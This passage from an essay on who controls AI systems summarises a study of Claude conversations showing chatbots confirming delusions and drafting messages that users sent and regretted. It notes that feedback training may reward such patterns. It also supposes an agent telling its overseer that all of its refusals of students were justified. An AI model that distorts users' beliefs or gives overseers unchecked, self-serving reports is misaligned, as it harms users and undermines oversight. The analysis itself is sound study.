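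In the Medicare case, a stop button would not have helped anyone at OpenAI who didn't know about the files. Records that someone read the same day, or a barrier that the agent couldn't pass, might have helped. On Baum and colleagues' account, the company's ignorance in June doesn't excuse it from answering, because it could have taken precautions earlier. But that ignorance does show that the company had little control over this step, unless it had chosen not to look.

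### Influence from the system to the user

These systems can also influence the people who use them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of their findings concern what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

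A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, such as by counting conversations in which the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user hands over a moral decision. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent.

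The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

The true rates of harm could well be higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. The ratings, which another Claude model made, are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

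In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the chatbot wrote complete messages with instructions about when to send them. Many users seem to have sent them as written. Some who sent the chatbot's drafts later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had acted on the chatbot's words much as Tom acted on Maya's, without working out for themselves what to do. But Maya would have sent Tom elsewhere if she had wanted something else. Nobody at Anthropic was choosing what these users said to their partners, so unless the chatbot had aims of its own, it influenced them without anyone controlling them.

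The users also remained in charge. They could ignore the messages, and their partners would hold them responsible for any they sent. Some users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, but this didn't make it accountable for the results. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

A developer could turn this influence into control if it could choose what users would believe or do and reliably bring that about. The study gives no evidence that anyone has done this, but it suggests how the influence could grow unintentionally. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so training a chatbot on such ratings might reward the behaviour that creates this potential. Among conversations that users sent in as feedback, the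 share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

An agent could influence its overseer in a similar way. Suppose the research lead asks her agent whether it has treated students fairly, and it replies that every refusal had a good reason. If she accepts this, she will leave the agenda as it is. She would do better to count the refusals herself or ask the students.
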